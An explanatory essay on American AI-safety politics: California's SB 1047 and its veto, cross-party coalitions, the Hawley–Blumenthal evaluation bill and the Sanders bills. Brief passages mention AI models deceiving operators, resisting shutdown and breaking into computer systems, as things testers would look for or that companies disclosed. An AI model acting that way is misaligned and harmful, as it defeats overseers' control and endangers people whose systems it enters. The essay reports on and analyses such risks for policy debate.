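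Wiener weakened the bill in August 2024, partly in response to suggestions from Anthropic. He dropped a proposed regulatory division and gave enforcement to the attorney general. He also replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with a duty to take "reasonable care", a familiar standard in American law based on how a careful developer would have behaved. Kohler reports that the attorney general could seek civil penalties only in limited circumstances, such as when somebody had already suffered harm. Some supporters thought this conceded too much, because the power to act before harm happens is the most valuable part of the law when the harm may be impossible to compensate.

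### Supporters and opponents

Three organisations sponsored the bill. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund represented researchers worried about extinction, and Encode Justice grew out of a network of teenage activists. Economic Security California Action, a progressive group, had come up with CalCompute. Alexander believes that somebody combined the group's wish list with the AI-risk advocates' in a single bill. The group's director, Teri Olle, spoke mostly about power. She said it was "long past due that we hold Big Tech accountable", according to a release from Senator Scott Wiener's office, *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*.

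Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for their work on neural networks, supported SB 1047, as did Buterin and the law professor Lawrence Lessig. Elon Musk endorsed it in August, a month after endorsing Donald Trump for president, and called the decision a "tough call". Musk was feuding with OpenAI, but the bill would also have covered his own AI company. His support made it harder to portray the bill as a project of Democrats who disliked technology.

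The actors' union SAG-AFTRA wrote to Newsom in support of the bill. Alexander read its letter as mainly about AI copying actors' voices and taking their jobs, which the bill did nothing to prevent. Brice (2024) reported in *California’s governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* that more than a hundred Hollywood figures, including Shonda Rhimes and Mark Hamill, later signed a statement of support. That statement dealt more directly with catastrophe than the union's letter did. Ball claimed that some of the actors dismissed catastrophic risk altogether and supported the bill because it would hurt AI.

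Andreessen Horowitz campaigned publicly against the bill. OpenAI, one of the large AI companies that opposed it, argued that Congress rather than a state should deal with threats to national security. The best-known politicians who opposed the bill were Democrats. Nancy Pelosi, a former Speaker of the House who represented San Francisco, urged Newsom to veto it, and so did the city's mayor, London Breed. Lofgren, Ro Khanna and Anna Eshoo, the Silicon Valley representatives who had voted against FOSTA, opposed it too. Alexander's "boring" explanation for Pelosi's position, that many of her constituents and donors invest in technology, is sufficient without the conspiratorial ones he also offers, which include her own investments and a rivalry with Wiener.

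Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, made the most influential case for open models. She feared that nobody would build on a model that its original developer might have to shut down. The amendments partly addressed this concern by limiting the shutdown duty to models "controlled by the developer", which excluded copies that other people had downloaded. But a company that published its weights could still face a lawsuit over what somebody did with them, so it might have chosen not to publish. Li had a financial interest, since her AI start-up had raised $230 million from investors including Andreessen Horowitz, but many academics without start-ups shared her concern.

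### Votes and polls

The Senate first passed SB 1047 in May 2024 by 32 votes to 1, when few people outside AI were paying attention. After the summer's lobbying, the Assembly passed the amended bill on 28 August and the Senate approved the amendments the next day. The official totals were 48–16 in the Assembly, according to the California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2024), and 30–9 in the Senate, according to the legislative tracker FastDemocracy. Wiener's office announced slightly different results, 49–15 in *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly* and 29–9 for the Senate vote, probably because legislators may add or change votes after the count.

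| Assembly vote, 28 August 2024 | For | Against | Did not vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 46 | 7 | 9 |
| Republicans | 2 | 9 | 6 |

Only two of the Assembly's 17 Republicans, Devon Mathis and Marie Waldron, voted for the bill, though Wiener called the vote bipartisan. The opposition included members of both parties. Some of the nine Democrats who did not vote may have been absent, but California legislators often abstain when they dislike a bill and don't want to vote against a colleague.

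Republican voters were more favourable to SB 1047 than Republican legislators were. The best evidence comes from a poll that Ball designed with Daniel Colson of the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), which campaigns for AI regulation. They agreed on the questions because each side had complained about earlier polls. Their description of the bill included both the danger of cyberattacks and biological weapons and the fear that the rules would harm open-source AI and concentrate power. In AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it*, 62 percent of 1,018 likely California voters supported the bill and 25 percent opposed it. Support was 68 percent among Democrats, 58 percent among independents and 53 percent among Republicans.

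Other polls show how much the wording mattered. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, told voters that small start-ups might have to pay tens of millions of dollars for disobeying "state bureaucrats", and found 28 percent in favour. A sponsor of the bill paid for a national poll that described safety tests against catastrophes such as a collapse of the power grid, and found 78 percent in favour. Most respondents were probably hearing about SB 1047 for the first time. Even in the joint poll, support fell to 48 percent, with 33 percent opposed, when the pollsters named prominent supporters and opponents. The joint poll is good evidence that voters of both parties liked the idea, but not that they cared enough to punish a governor for rejecting it.

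### Newsom's veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He wrote that he agreed with Wiener about not waiting for a catastrophe, but thought a model's size was a poor guide to its danger. Small specialised models might be just as dangerous, he argued, while the bill put strict requirements on even the basic functions of large ones. He preferred rules based on where and how people used AI.

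Alexander thought this reasoning was a pretext, since nobody in the debate had asked for small models to be regulated. He also had a strong reply to Newsom's alternative, rules on use. He argued that they could not deal with terrorism, because al-Qaeda would not comply with Californian rules for users if it adapted a published model to make a weapon. Newsom's point about cost was stronger, because training gets cheaper and a threshold of $100 million could soon miss dangerous models. But the bill already provided for this by requiring a state agency to update the definition of a covered model every year from 2027.

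Alexander suspected that donors influenced Newsom more than arguments did. He named Ron Conway, an investor who had given $200,000 to help Newsom survive a 2021 recall election and who apparently lobbied against SB 1047. Alexander said he didn't fully understand Conway's motives. Newsom also had a political reason to avoid offending the AI industry, since 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California.

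Alexander's next argument used share prices. Opponents had said the bill would devastate the AI industry, and on the day before the veto a prediction market put its chance of becoming law at 33 percent. The veto removed that chance, so AI shares should have risen by about a third of whatever damage investors expected. Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet and Microsoft rose by about 0.5 percent on average, the same as the wider technology market. This is good evidence against the most extreme predictions but little evidence against a modest cost. If investors had expected the law to reduce the companies' value by 1 percent, the veto would have raised their shares by only about a third of a percent, which is well within a normal day's movement.

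On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that Li and other experts would advise him on new rules. Alexander expected nothing from them, because Li had opposed the bill. But their report endorsed transparency rules, and Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after the veto.

### Socialists or techno-optimists

The defeat of SB 1047 left AI-risk advocates angry with people they had considered part of their own community. Kevin Frazier, a law professor, said on a Lawfare podcast that the bill had become a "litmus test" for membership in the AI-safety community. People who took the danger seriously but thought the bill was badly written were no longer fully welcome.

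Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast connected with effective altruism, asked whether the movement should now join a "popular front" behind one large bill, which would combine SB 1047 with measures on disinformation, AI ethics and the concerns of unions and actors. Ball, then at the Mercatus Center, a free-market institute at George Mason University, urged against it. He worried that AI safety would become "just another generic left-wing cause", though he admitted that the alliance might work. In 2025 he helped write the Trump administration's plan for AI.

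Ball objected partly to the laws that such an alliance would produce. California already required would-be state contractors to document their use of generative AI, and he feared similar paperwork for every new use of a computer. He also thought the movement would lose what made it distinctive, its members' enthusiasm for technology in general. He proposed splitting SB 1047 into smaller questions, each of which he thought people on both sides could agree on, such as whether to require audits, protect whistleblowers or make companies publish safety information.

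Alexander replied that SB 1047 had already been the compromise. He said Wiener had made repeated concessions, and the industry had still claimed the bill would destroy California's economy. He challenged Ball to name any opponents who would accept a slightly weaker version.

He was also more hopeful about the left than he had been a year earlier. Socialists used to accuse people like him of exaggerating AI's power to advertise it. That accusation was hard to sustain after SB 1047, because AI-risk advocates had fought some of the largest companies in the industry. Jacobin's *With Newsom’s Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy* (2024) took the advocates' side and attributed the industry's opposition to its wish to avoid liability. Nathan Robinson, the editor of the socialist magazine *Current Affairs*, wrote that he used to dismiss most claims about AI as hype but had changed his mind after using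 it. Robinson now worried about autonomous weapons, engineered pandemics and institutions "over which we have no control".

Alexander thought his own side had moved as well. In 2010, when nobody knew what advanced AI would look like, rationalists concentrated on runaway superintelligence because it was the only risk large enough to foresee that early. They had since added bioterrorism, war between great powers and extreme inequality to their concerns. He did not propose becoming a socialist, but compared the alliance to the American-Soviet one against Hitler and suggested taking whichever deal was better.

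The evidence that socialists have changed their minds is weaker than Alexander's account at first suggests. Alexander acknowledges that Garrison Lovely, who wrote *Jacobin*'s coverage, is an effective altruist, and coverage in two magazines doesn't show a broader shift among socialists. Gebru and other AI-ethics researchers still considered talk of extinction a distraction. The unions and actors who supported SB 1047 mostly wanted protection for jobs and likenesses, and had no particular reason to keep supporting a bill about biological weapons if somebody offered them a better one about work.

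SB 53 offers some evidence for both men's views. It resembles Ball's proposal because it keeps only some parts of SB 1047 and drops the audits. But Encode and Economic Security California Action sponsored it, as they had SB 1047, so the movement kept its progressive allies without a bill covering every left-wing complaint about AI.

### The approach to conservatives

After January 2025, Republicans controlled the White House and both chambers of Congress, so an alliance with Californian progressives was of little use in Washington. AI-risk advocates needed people Republicans would listen to, and new organisations hired them.

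Brendan Steinhauser, who leads the Alliance for Secure AI, is a Republican campaign strategist who organised for the Tea Party, the conservative movement against taxes and government spending. Mark Beall, who handles government relations for the AI Policy Network, worked on AI policy at the Pentagon during Trump's first term. Both groups present themselves as bipartisan, as does Americans for Responsible Innovation, whose president, Brad Carson, is a former Democratic congressman.

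Peyton Hornberger, who runs communications for the Alliance, told Transformer that concerns about AI fall into "two big buckets": immediate harms, such as chatbots that worsen a teenager's mental illness, and long-term threats to humanity. The immediate harms are easier to explain to a state legislator, and they concern people who already want to protect children from social media. But a law on children's chatbots would do little about a model that can help make a pathogen, so advocates still have to persuade the same people that the long-term threats are real.

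Steinhauser gives a religious explanation for why some conservatives accept warnings of AI catastrophe. Evangelical Christians believe that God made humans in his image and gave them a special place, and that nothing should supersede them. They may be firm allies against superintelligence, but they differ from the movement's founders about what is wrong with it. The extropians wanted to surpass human limits, and Yudkowsky and Bostrom feared that a careless attempt would kill everybody. An evangelical might object even to a perfectly safe superintelligence. Both groups can agree to stop developing superintelligence for now, but they may disagree about when to resume.

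Some religious conservatives want AI development to continue. In May 2025, a group of Christian ministers wrote to the White House asking for caution but saying they wanted the AI revolution "accelerating responsibly", a position closer to SB 53 than to a ban.

Public First has tried to solve the partisan problem by having a leader from each party. Carson runs it with Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah. On 17 July 2026 its advocacy arm, Public First Action, announced a $15 million project to build support for AI safeguards among Republicans and conservatives (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*). That is a large sum for persuasion within one party, but much less than the $200 million that technology companies and investors had pledged to two super PACs the previous summer. Anthropic's money is also a handicap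 with this audience, because Sacks had spent months telling Republicans that the company wanted regulation for its own benefit.

### The 2025 statement on superintelligence

The widest coalition so far formed around a statement of about thirty words, published in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, which had also organised the 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause. The statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence, at least until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and controllably and the public strongly supported it.

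Hinton and Bengio signed, as they had with earlier warnings. Less predictable signatories included Steve Bannon, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, and Susan Rice, President Obama's former national security adviser. Mike Mullen, once the highest-ranking officer in the American military, also signed, as did Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry and his wife, Meghan. Tens of thousands of members of the public signed within days.

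A politician or celebrity risks little by signing, and the text was short enough for each of them to imagine a different policy. It didn't specify who would decide that scientists agreed, how a government would recognise superintelligence before somebody built it, or what would happen if China refused to take part. A worldwide ban would need inspections of data centres and probably a treaty. Bannon has spent his career attacking international institutions and Rice was US ambassador to the United Nations, so they might disagree about such a treaty. The statement shows that fear of superintelligence can unite people who agree on little else, but specific obligations are harder to agree on. SB 1047 ran into trouble only after Wiener had set out what each party would have to do.

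## Populist conservatives and progressives who want AI restrained

Populist conservatives such as Steve Bannon want large technology companies restrained for the sake of workers, families or religion. Progressives, led by Senator Bernie Sanders, want to restrain the same companies. Bannon signed the statement against superintelligence, and five months later Sanders quoted it in a bill, crediting Hinton, Bengio and "other technology leaders". Both men attended the same AI conference in September 2026, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). Both groups care about workers, but they differ on much else, and some members of each have shown little interest in the risk of an AI catastrophe.

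### The case from the populist right

Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, heard about the moratorium in the summer of 2025, after her legislature had passed protections for children that dealt with AI and finished its session. The legislature meets only every two years, so if Congress had cancelled the protections, she could not have tried again until 2027. She wrote an open letter asking the US Senate to drop the moratorium, which it did by 99 votes to 1. Paxton told Transformer that she wanted Texas to remain a "light touch regulation state", but she had been a teacher and school counsellor for more than twenty years and didn't want companies to "beta-test on our kids".

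Adam Raine, who was 16, took his own life in April 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI, which denies responsibility, and testified before Congress that September. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, raised a teenager's suicide in a speech the same month. He also attacked Meta over internal documents that had allowed its chatbots to have "sensual" conversations with children. *Senator Hawley Warns ‘AI Threatens the Working Man’ at NatCon5* (2025), published by his Senate office, quotes his demand for strict technical standards on what chatbots say to minors. He also wanted Congress to consider age verification, which the GUARD Act would require.

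Other conservatives object to what AI companies are trying to build. Joe Allen, who works on Bannon's *War Room* programme and describes himself as a heterodox Christian, calls the attempt to make something greater than the human mind one of the "most blasphemous endeavors". He told Transformer that the result would be "a de facto God" and that even an atheist should find this disturbing. Jeff Grenell, a pastor who trains other pastors, has a more modest worry. He lets his students use AI to outline sermons but not to write them, because he thinks the content should come from their own minds and hearts.

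Hawley draws a political conclusion from similar beliefs. In the 2025 speech, he attacked transhumanism, the wish to use technology to escape human limits. He argued that people are "creatures—not gods", that their limits make them humble and compassionate, and that because there is only one God, no class of men may rule the rest. *The right's looming war over AI*, an article in the evangelical magazine WORLD, noted that he was far from the only speaker at the conference to denounce transhumanism. Hawley overstates transhumanism's importance to an industry that mostly sells software to offices, but the connection between them goes back to the extropians.

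Bannon's case for restraining AI is about jobs and the nation. He wants to limit the power of global corporations over American workers, and he thinks technology executives, whom he calls "broligarchs", have bought their way into Trump's circle. In NBC News' *AI becomes a political wedge issue, creating odd bedfellows across parties*, he complained that someone opening a nail salon on Capitol Hill faces more regulation than AI companies do. His allies were already angry with those companies for hiring foreign engineers on temporary visas, and a new $100,000 visa fee didn't satisfy them.

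Vice President Vance tries to reconcile this nationalism with support for AI. He says robots help blue-collar workers, while immigrants replace them. Better tools might help a builder, but this argument offers little to a graduate looking for office work. Hawley cited a chief executive's prediction that half of entry-level white-collar jobs could disappear within five years. Ryan Girdusky, a consultant who helped run a super PAC for Vance, told NBC that job losses from AI were his "big fear" for Republicans.

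Hawley's distrust of technology companies began with social media. In 2019 he introduced a bill to remove Section 230's protection from the largest platforms unless the FTC certified every two years that their moderation was politically neutral. Simon & Schuster cancelled his book *The Tyranny of Big Tech* after the January 2021 attack on the Capitol because he had led objections to the election results. The National Conservatism Conference, where he gave the 2025 speech, changed its focus too. Its earlier technology debates dealt partly with censorship, according to The Daily Signal's *6 Takeaways From the National Conservatism Conference* (2025), but that year's speakers concentrated on AI.

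Andreessen and Sacks concluded from the dispute over moderation that officials and activists would capture AI if the law gave them an opening, whereas Hawley concluded from it that the companies had too much power. In a June 2026 speech, he told Republicans that they could be "the party of the boardroom" or "the party of the covenant", by which he meant workers, families and small towns (Josh Hawley's Senate office, *Hawley Keynotes American Compass New World Gala*, 2026).

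### The Hawley–Blumenthal evaluation bill

Hawley's most detailed proposal on catastrophic risk is the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), which he and Richard Blumenthal introduced on 29 September. It would give the Energy Department 90 days to start testing AI systems trained with more than 10^26 calculations, the same threshold as in SB 1047. The department runs the national laboratories that maintain America's nuclear weapons, so it already employs scientists who can handle classified information.

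Developers would have to take part and hand over a model's code, training data and weights if the department asked. Anyone who released a model without complying, by selling access or publishing its weights, would be fined at least $1 million a day. Government testers would try to get around the model's safeguards as skillfully as a sophisticated attacker. They would look for signs that the model could deceive its operators, resist being shut down or help an enemy build weapons, and then give the developer a formal report.

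The bill would require developers to take part in the programme and supply the requested material, but it would not let the department block a model that did badly. Within 360 days the department would have to recommend a permanent system of oversight, possibly including licences, and Congress would later decide whether to go further. If superintelligence seemed likely, the department would also have to develop options for controlling it, including "potential nationalization". The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

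The definitions are as loose as the ones EFF disliked in SB 1047. A "loss-of-control scenario" includes any case where a system operates beyond the scope its operators intended, which would cover an airline's chatbot giving cooking advice. The looseness matters less than it did in California because the bill attaches no penalty to an incident, but it would matter more if Congress copied the definition into a licensing law. The programme might also put copies of the most capable American models in one department, where a single break-in could expose all of them.

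Hawley and Blumenthal list a significant erosion of "civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets" among the incidents testers should anticipate. The phrase brings populist concerns into a bill about national security, but a laboratory test can't show what a model will do to employment. The ban on release also doesn't stop a company from using an untested model internally. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, urged senators to require evaluations during development and internal use too.

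He was speaking on 30 September 2026 at a hearing that Hawley chaired on AI agents that had broken into computer systems. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reported that two weeks earlier Hawley and Blumenthal had asked congressional leaders for a vote on their bill, writing that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough." House Speaker Mike Johnson signalled that the House would not act on AI before the midterm elections. President Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax. The day before the hearing, he had announced that AI executives had signed safety commitments that he called "morally binding".

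Many conservative activists share Hawley's position, but most Republican senators do not. He had little support from fellow Republicans even in his own subcommittee. Rick Scott of Florida and Joni Ernst of Iowa both stressed competition with China, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

### The progressive case

Sanders has put most of the progressive case into a single bill. In March 2026 he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a moratorium on building or upgrading AI data centres. The Senate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, opens with predictions by rich men and lists the net worth of several. Elon Musk ($826.6 billion) says that robots will replace all jobs. Jeff Bezos ($233 billion) reportedly plans to replace at least 600,000 warehouse workers with machines. Larry Ellison of Oracle ($203 billion)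 predicts that citizens will be "on their best behavior" because computers will be recording everything. The bill also cites Dario Amodei's forecast about entry-level jobs, apparently the same one Hawley used. Sanders is relying on people he calls oligarchs, and executives who sell automation have a reason to exaggerate its effects, but if they are right, the gains will go mainly to them.

The bill therefore requires laws that prevent AI from displacing workers and share the companies' wealth with the public. In June Sanders proposed sharing that wealth through a public investment fund, paid for by a one-time tax on the stock of the largest AI companies. If AI moved income from wages to profits, the fund would return some of it to Americans. That would help people without wages, who would gain little from the falling prices that Andreessen predicts.

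Progressives object to surveillance by employers and shops as well as by the police. Representative Greg Casar wants to ban "surveillance pricing", in which a company uses personal data to estimate the most a particular customer will pay. His bill would also stop employers from using such data to set individual wages. He said Delta Air Lines already sets fares this way, but Delta disputes that it uses personal data (Straight Arrow News' *Populists on the left and right see AI as a threat*). Ocasio-Cortez has objected to the immigration agency ICE working with AI companies to watch Americans, and to people using AI to generate sexual images of women and children.

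Progressives draw on AI-ethics research about discrimination. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that guessed a person's sex from a photograph. None misclassified more than 0.8 percent of lighter-skinned men, but one misclassified 34.7 percent of darker-skinned women. Such mistakes matter more if similar software decides who gets a job interview or whom the police stop. Senator Ed Markey's AI Civil Rights Act, first introduced in 2024, would ban discriminatory algorithms in important decisions and require independent audits.

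The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, opposed the 2025 moratorium on state laws for similar reasons. Its co-director Amba Kak said that harms to children, workers and privacy were "no longer theoretical". She feared that companies would build their businesses around harmful practices before legislators acted, as social-media companies had (AI Now Institute).

Data centres give progressives something physical to regulate. Under the Sanders bill, construction could resume only after Congress passed laws requiring government approval of AI products before release. New centres would have to avoid raising electricity bills or worsening climate change, accept no subsidies, employ union labour and get nearby communities' consent. The bill would also ban exports of AI hardware to countries without comparable laws.

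The moratorium would last until all of these conditions were met. Even if Congress required the strictest safety tests, building data centres would remain illegal until it had also dealt with union apprenticeships. No law can fully prevent job displacement, so the moratorium might never end. It would slow the growth of American computing power, but developers could keep training models in existing data centres, and the export ban would give other countries a strong reason to buy Chinese chips.

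### Does talk of extinction distract from present harm?

Gebru and the linguist Emily Bender agree with much of that list but reject the claim that AI might kill everybody. Their best-known work is a 2021 paper, written with Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, that described language models as "stochastic parrots". In their view, a model strings words together according to patterns in its training text, without knowing what they mean. Gebru lost her job at Google in a dispute over the paper, although the company said she had resigned.

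Bender argues that a system trained only on the form of language cannot, even in principle, learn meaning, because nothing connects its words to the things they describe. If she is right, the machine has no mind that could turn against people, and warnings of extinction advertise a power the product doesn't have. Such warnings would also make the machine sound responsible for harm that a company has caused. The investor Roger McNamee told Transformer that companies needing trillions of dollars had to make AI look revolutionary. "This is why they started talking about p-doom", he said, using slang for the probability of catastrophe.

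McNamee has the history wrong, since Yudkowsky and Bostrom were worrying about superintelligence long before companies were selling chatbots. The companies may still benefit from the fear. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who has studied AI risk at Cambridge for years, understands why newcomers are suspicious when chief executives say their technology might destroy the world "and then they go and build it". One explanation is that each executive thinks a rival would be less careful. The advertising theory also can't explain the concern of people such as Hinton, who left Google before he began warning the public, or the lobbying by OpenAI and Google against SB 1047, a bill meant to address the dangers of their products.

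In Transformer, Dan Kagan-Kans replies that Bender treats a description of how a model works as a limit on what it can do. He compares this to dismissing climate change because carbon dioxide makes up only 0.04 percent of the atmosphere. A model trained to predict the next word can predict the last line of a calculation more reliably if it can calculate. Developers now also train models to solve problems step by step.

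Whether AI models understand language may also matter less than Bender suggests. AI companies have disclosed that their models broke into government websites and other firms' systems. An agent that shut down a hospital's computers would endanger patients even if it didn't understand what a hospital is.

Hoes and Gilardi's experiments suggest that the complaint about attention is weaker than it looks, but the complaint about responsibility deserves an answer, because "rogue AI" can sound like an excuse. Hawley has announced a bill that would make companies liable for recklessly designed agents and users liable for deploying them recklessly. He told the September hearing that agents are "a product" and that the people who made them should answer for the damage. Paul Ohm, a Georgetown law professor, warned senators there that hacking laws might not work well because prosecutors often have to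 prove intent. He recommended strict liability, under which a developer pays for the damage even if nobody can show that it was careless. Strict liability would give Gebru the corporate accountability she wants in the cases that frighten AI-risk advocates.

### Leftists who changed their minds

Some writers on the left have moved toward the AI-risk advocates. Nathan Robinson of *Current Affairs* once dismissed the danger largely because it sounded like science fiction, according to a hostile blog post, *Nathan Robinson's Primary Argument Against AI Risk*. He later interviewed Garrison Lovely, the *Jacobin* writer he had been arguing with, for the magazine's *What Harms Will AI Cause, and What Can We Do About Them?*, and then wrote that using AI had changed his mind about the hype. In 2026 the magazine published *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn't Exist*, which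 left open whether AI would cause extinction but argued that it clearly risked many kinds of catastrophe. Robinson has changed his mind more clearly about what AI can do than about whether it will kill everybody.

*The Nation* has changed too. Kagan-Kans used it as an example of the left's complacency because it had compared AI's knowledge to a calculator's. In September 2026 the magazine published *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (Futrelle, 2026), which told readers to be afraid and "regulate aggressively". One article doesn't mean the magazine's readers have changed their minds, and the Dutch historian Rutger Bregman still calls AI denial "a problem of the left" in *An Inconvenient Truth About AI*. The shift has been clearest among politicians, who hear from worried constituents.

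### Who believes in the catastrophe

Voters are frightened of AI and dislike AI companies, so politicians have reasons to talk about catastrophe whether or not they expect one. This makes their speeches weak evidence of what they believe. Their bills are better evidence, especially provisions that would be pointless if the danger weren't real.

Sanders's concern about AI extends beyond wages and electricity bills. He and Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026, which would permanently prohibit superintelligence and pause work on the most advanced models until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Some violations could bring 20 years in prison. In December he told the Senate there was "a real possibility that AI could escape human control" and threaten humanity's existence (Giella, *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency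 Over AI, Demands Ban*, 2026).

The ban has a serious drafting problem. According to the sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, it covers systems that match or exceed human abilities "across a broad range of domains or tasks". Current models may already meet that definition, depending on how a court reads "broad".

Casar backed the same ban and said superintelligence could kill Americans. Earlier in the year he had urged Democrats to become "AI populists", arguing that AI was turning "a few billionaires into trillionaires" (Dahlkamp and Brugger, *Bernie Sanders, Greg Casar call for ban on artificial superintelligence*, 2026). His economic concerns probably led him to worry about catastrophe, and he now campaigns on both.

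Ocasio-Cortez is harder to place. She speaks of the "existential harm AI poses to our society", but her examples are surveillance, deepfakes and electricity bills. The March release announcing her data-centre bill with Sanders said that harmful AI products threatened "the future of humanity" (Bernie Sanders's Senate office, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026). The equivalent line in her own June release, *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), refers instead to "long-term economic and social stability". A staff member may have preferred that phrase, but it fits the rest of what she says.

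On the right, Bannon signed the superintelligence statement and has told NBC that AI may be "the most dangerous thing we're dealing with right now". In May 2026 he and more than 60 other Trump allies asked the president to require testing and approval of the most powerful models before release. The issue also helps him against the technology executives who compete with him for Trump's attention, so his political interests align with his convictions. Hawley talks mostly about work and children, but his evaluation bill would require the government to study "existential threats to humanity". Paxton bases his case on protecting children, while Allen objects to AI on religious grounds that would apply even if it never harmed anyone.

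The technology critic Brian Merchant is unusually open about using a fear he doesn't share. In *The politics and possibilities of ‘AI could kill us all’* (2026), he writes that AI will not exterminate the human race, but that the idea "may help fuel the movement" against big technology companies. AI-risk advocates can work with allies like Merchant on a bill to make companies liable, but may lose their support if the companies offer higher wages and lower electricity bills in exchange for being allowed to build faster.

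### Demand by demand

On 16 September 2026 a coalition wrote to the Senate's leaders about catastrophic risk from AI. Its members included Public Citizen, a progressive consumer group, and the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), which also signed, published the letter. The coalition asked for binding government safety standards, mandatory independent audits, and a federal law that left states free to go further. The letter didn't mention discrimination or misinformation, issues on which the signatories would have found it harder to agree.

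| Demand | Populist right | Progressive left |
|---|---|---|
| Protect children from chatbots | Yes, with age checks | Yes, but divided over age checks |
| Make AI companies liable for harm | Yes | Yes |
| Restrain data centres | End subsidies and respect local objections | Halt construction until Congress acts |
| Ban algorithms with discriminatory effects | Mostly no | Yes |
| Who should have the power | The president (Bannon) or an existing department (Hawley) | A new federal department |
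| Moderation of lawful posts | Less | More |

Populist conservatives and progressives overlap on child safety and liability. In September 2025 Hawley and Dick Durbin, a liberal Democrat, introduced a bill to let people sue AI developers under product-liability law, which also covers defective cars. A House Democrat has since proposed a separate draft bill to make such lawsuits easier, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Hawley and Ocasio-Cortez have both sponsored versions of the DEFIANCE Act, which would let people sue over sexual deepfakes of themselves. Lawsuits appeal to both groups because they need no new agency and a jury decides who was at fault. Age checks are more divisive because many progressives share EFF's privacy concerns.

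Opposition to data centres began locally and came from both left and right from the start. In *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge*, Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier (2026) describe progressives and Trump voters jointly opposing projects in states such as Maryland, Arizona and Michigan. Voters approved nearly all the restrictions on the ballot in November 2026. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, asks why the public should subsidise something that could put people out of work, and Bernie Sanders's bill would forbid such subsidies. But a rural conservative who wants to keep a data centre off nearby farmland may not want to stop one three states away or require union labour there.

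The split over discrimination goes back to the difference between civil rights and civil liberties. Suppose a program rejects applicants with employment gaps, and so turns away more mothers than fathers. Many progressives would make the employer justify the rule even if nobody meant to exclude women. Many conservatives reply that the rule treats every applicant alike and that punishing unequal results pushes employers toward quotas. In April 2025 Trump told federal agencies to stop enforcing this kind of claim as far as possible. The two groups' bills reflect the difference in their wording, with the Hawley–Blumenthal bill mentioning civil liberties but not civil rights, and the Sanders bill mentioning civil rights.

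They also disagree about who should hold power over the companies. Casar wants Congress to set limits and pay regulators to enforce them. Bannon, who in 2017 promised the "deconstruction of the administrative state", wants Trump to act directly. Presidential control would be quicker, but it would depend on the president's goodwill, and the government's treatment of Anthropic shows how he might use it against a company he dislikes. A Democratic successor would inherit the same power. Hawley's temporary programme is a possible compromise, because Congress would have to approve any change to which models it covers. His mention of nationalisation brings him close to Sanders, who wants partial public ownership of AI companies.

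Content moderation is probably the hardest issue for populist conservatives and progressives to agree on, and their dispute over how much platforms should remove could also defeat an AI bill. If progressives added a duty to stop chatbots from spreading misinformation, conservatives who supported tests for dangerous capabilities would have reason to suspect that the government wanted to decide what chatbots may say about elections, vaccines or gender.

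## Does the experience of social media show what to do about AI?

Hawley and Blumenthal worked on social media policy before turning to AI, and both have treated AI as a second chance for Congress. Many supporters of AI regulation likewise argue that government waited too long to act on Facebook and Instagram and should not wait again. Others conclude from the same twenty years of social media that legislators panicked.

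### A second chance for Congress

In May 2023 Blumenthal opened a Senate hearing on AI by playing a statement that ChatGPT had written, read in a voice that an AI program had cloned from his speeches. He then said that Congress had "failed to meet the moment on social media" and now had to act on AI "before the threats and the risks become real" (Hendrix, *Transcript*, 2023). He named Section 230 as a past mistake. He wanted companies to test their systems, disclose known risks and give independent researchers access.

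Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, was less sure and asked whether AI would be like the printing press, which spread knowledge and liberty, or the atom bomb. Dick Durbin, who chaired the full committee, said the committee had just approved four bills on the abuse of children online, an issue that had waited almost two decades. He added that the Senate's purpose was to slow things down, which made it a poor fit for fast-changing technology.

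Blumenthal kept returning to the comparison. At a later hearing he said the mistake with social media had been "to delay and disregard the danger" (Blumenthal's office, *Blumenthal Delivers Opening Remarks at Senate Hearing on Regulating Artificial Intelligence*). At a hearing with AI insiders, he offered the Senate's 91–3 vote for the Kids Online Safety Act as a model for AI bills (Tech Policy Press, *Transcript*), but that bill still hasn't become law.

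Teri Olle, whose group co-sponsored SB 1047, told an interviewer for Jacobin that social media had been the last moment like this one, but "we blinked", and people were still dealing with the damage (quoted in reading notes at Cabinets of Wisdom). Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute drew the same lesson when she opposed the moratorium, saying that it is "close to impossible to play catch up" with the industry.

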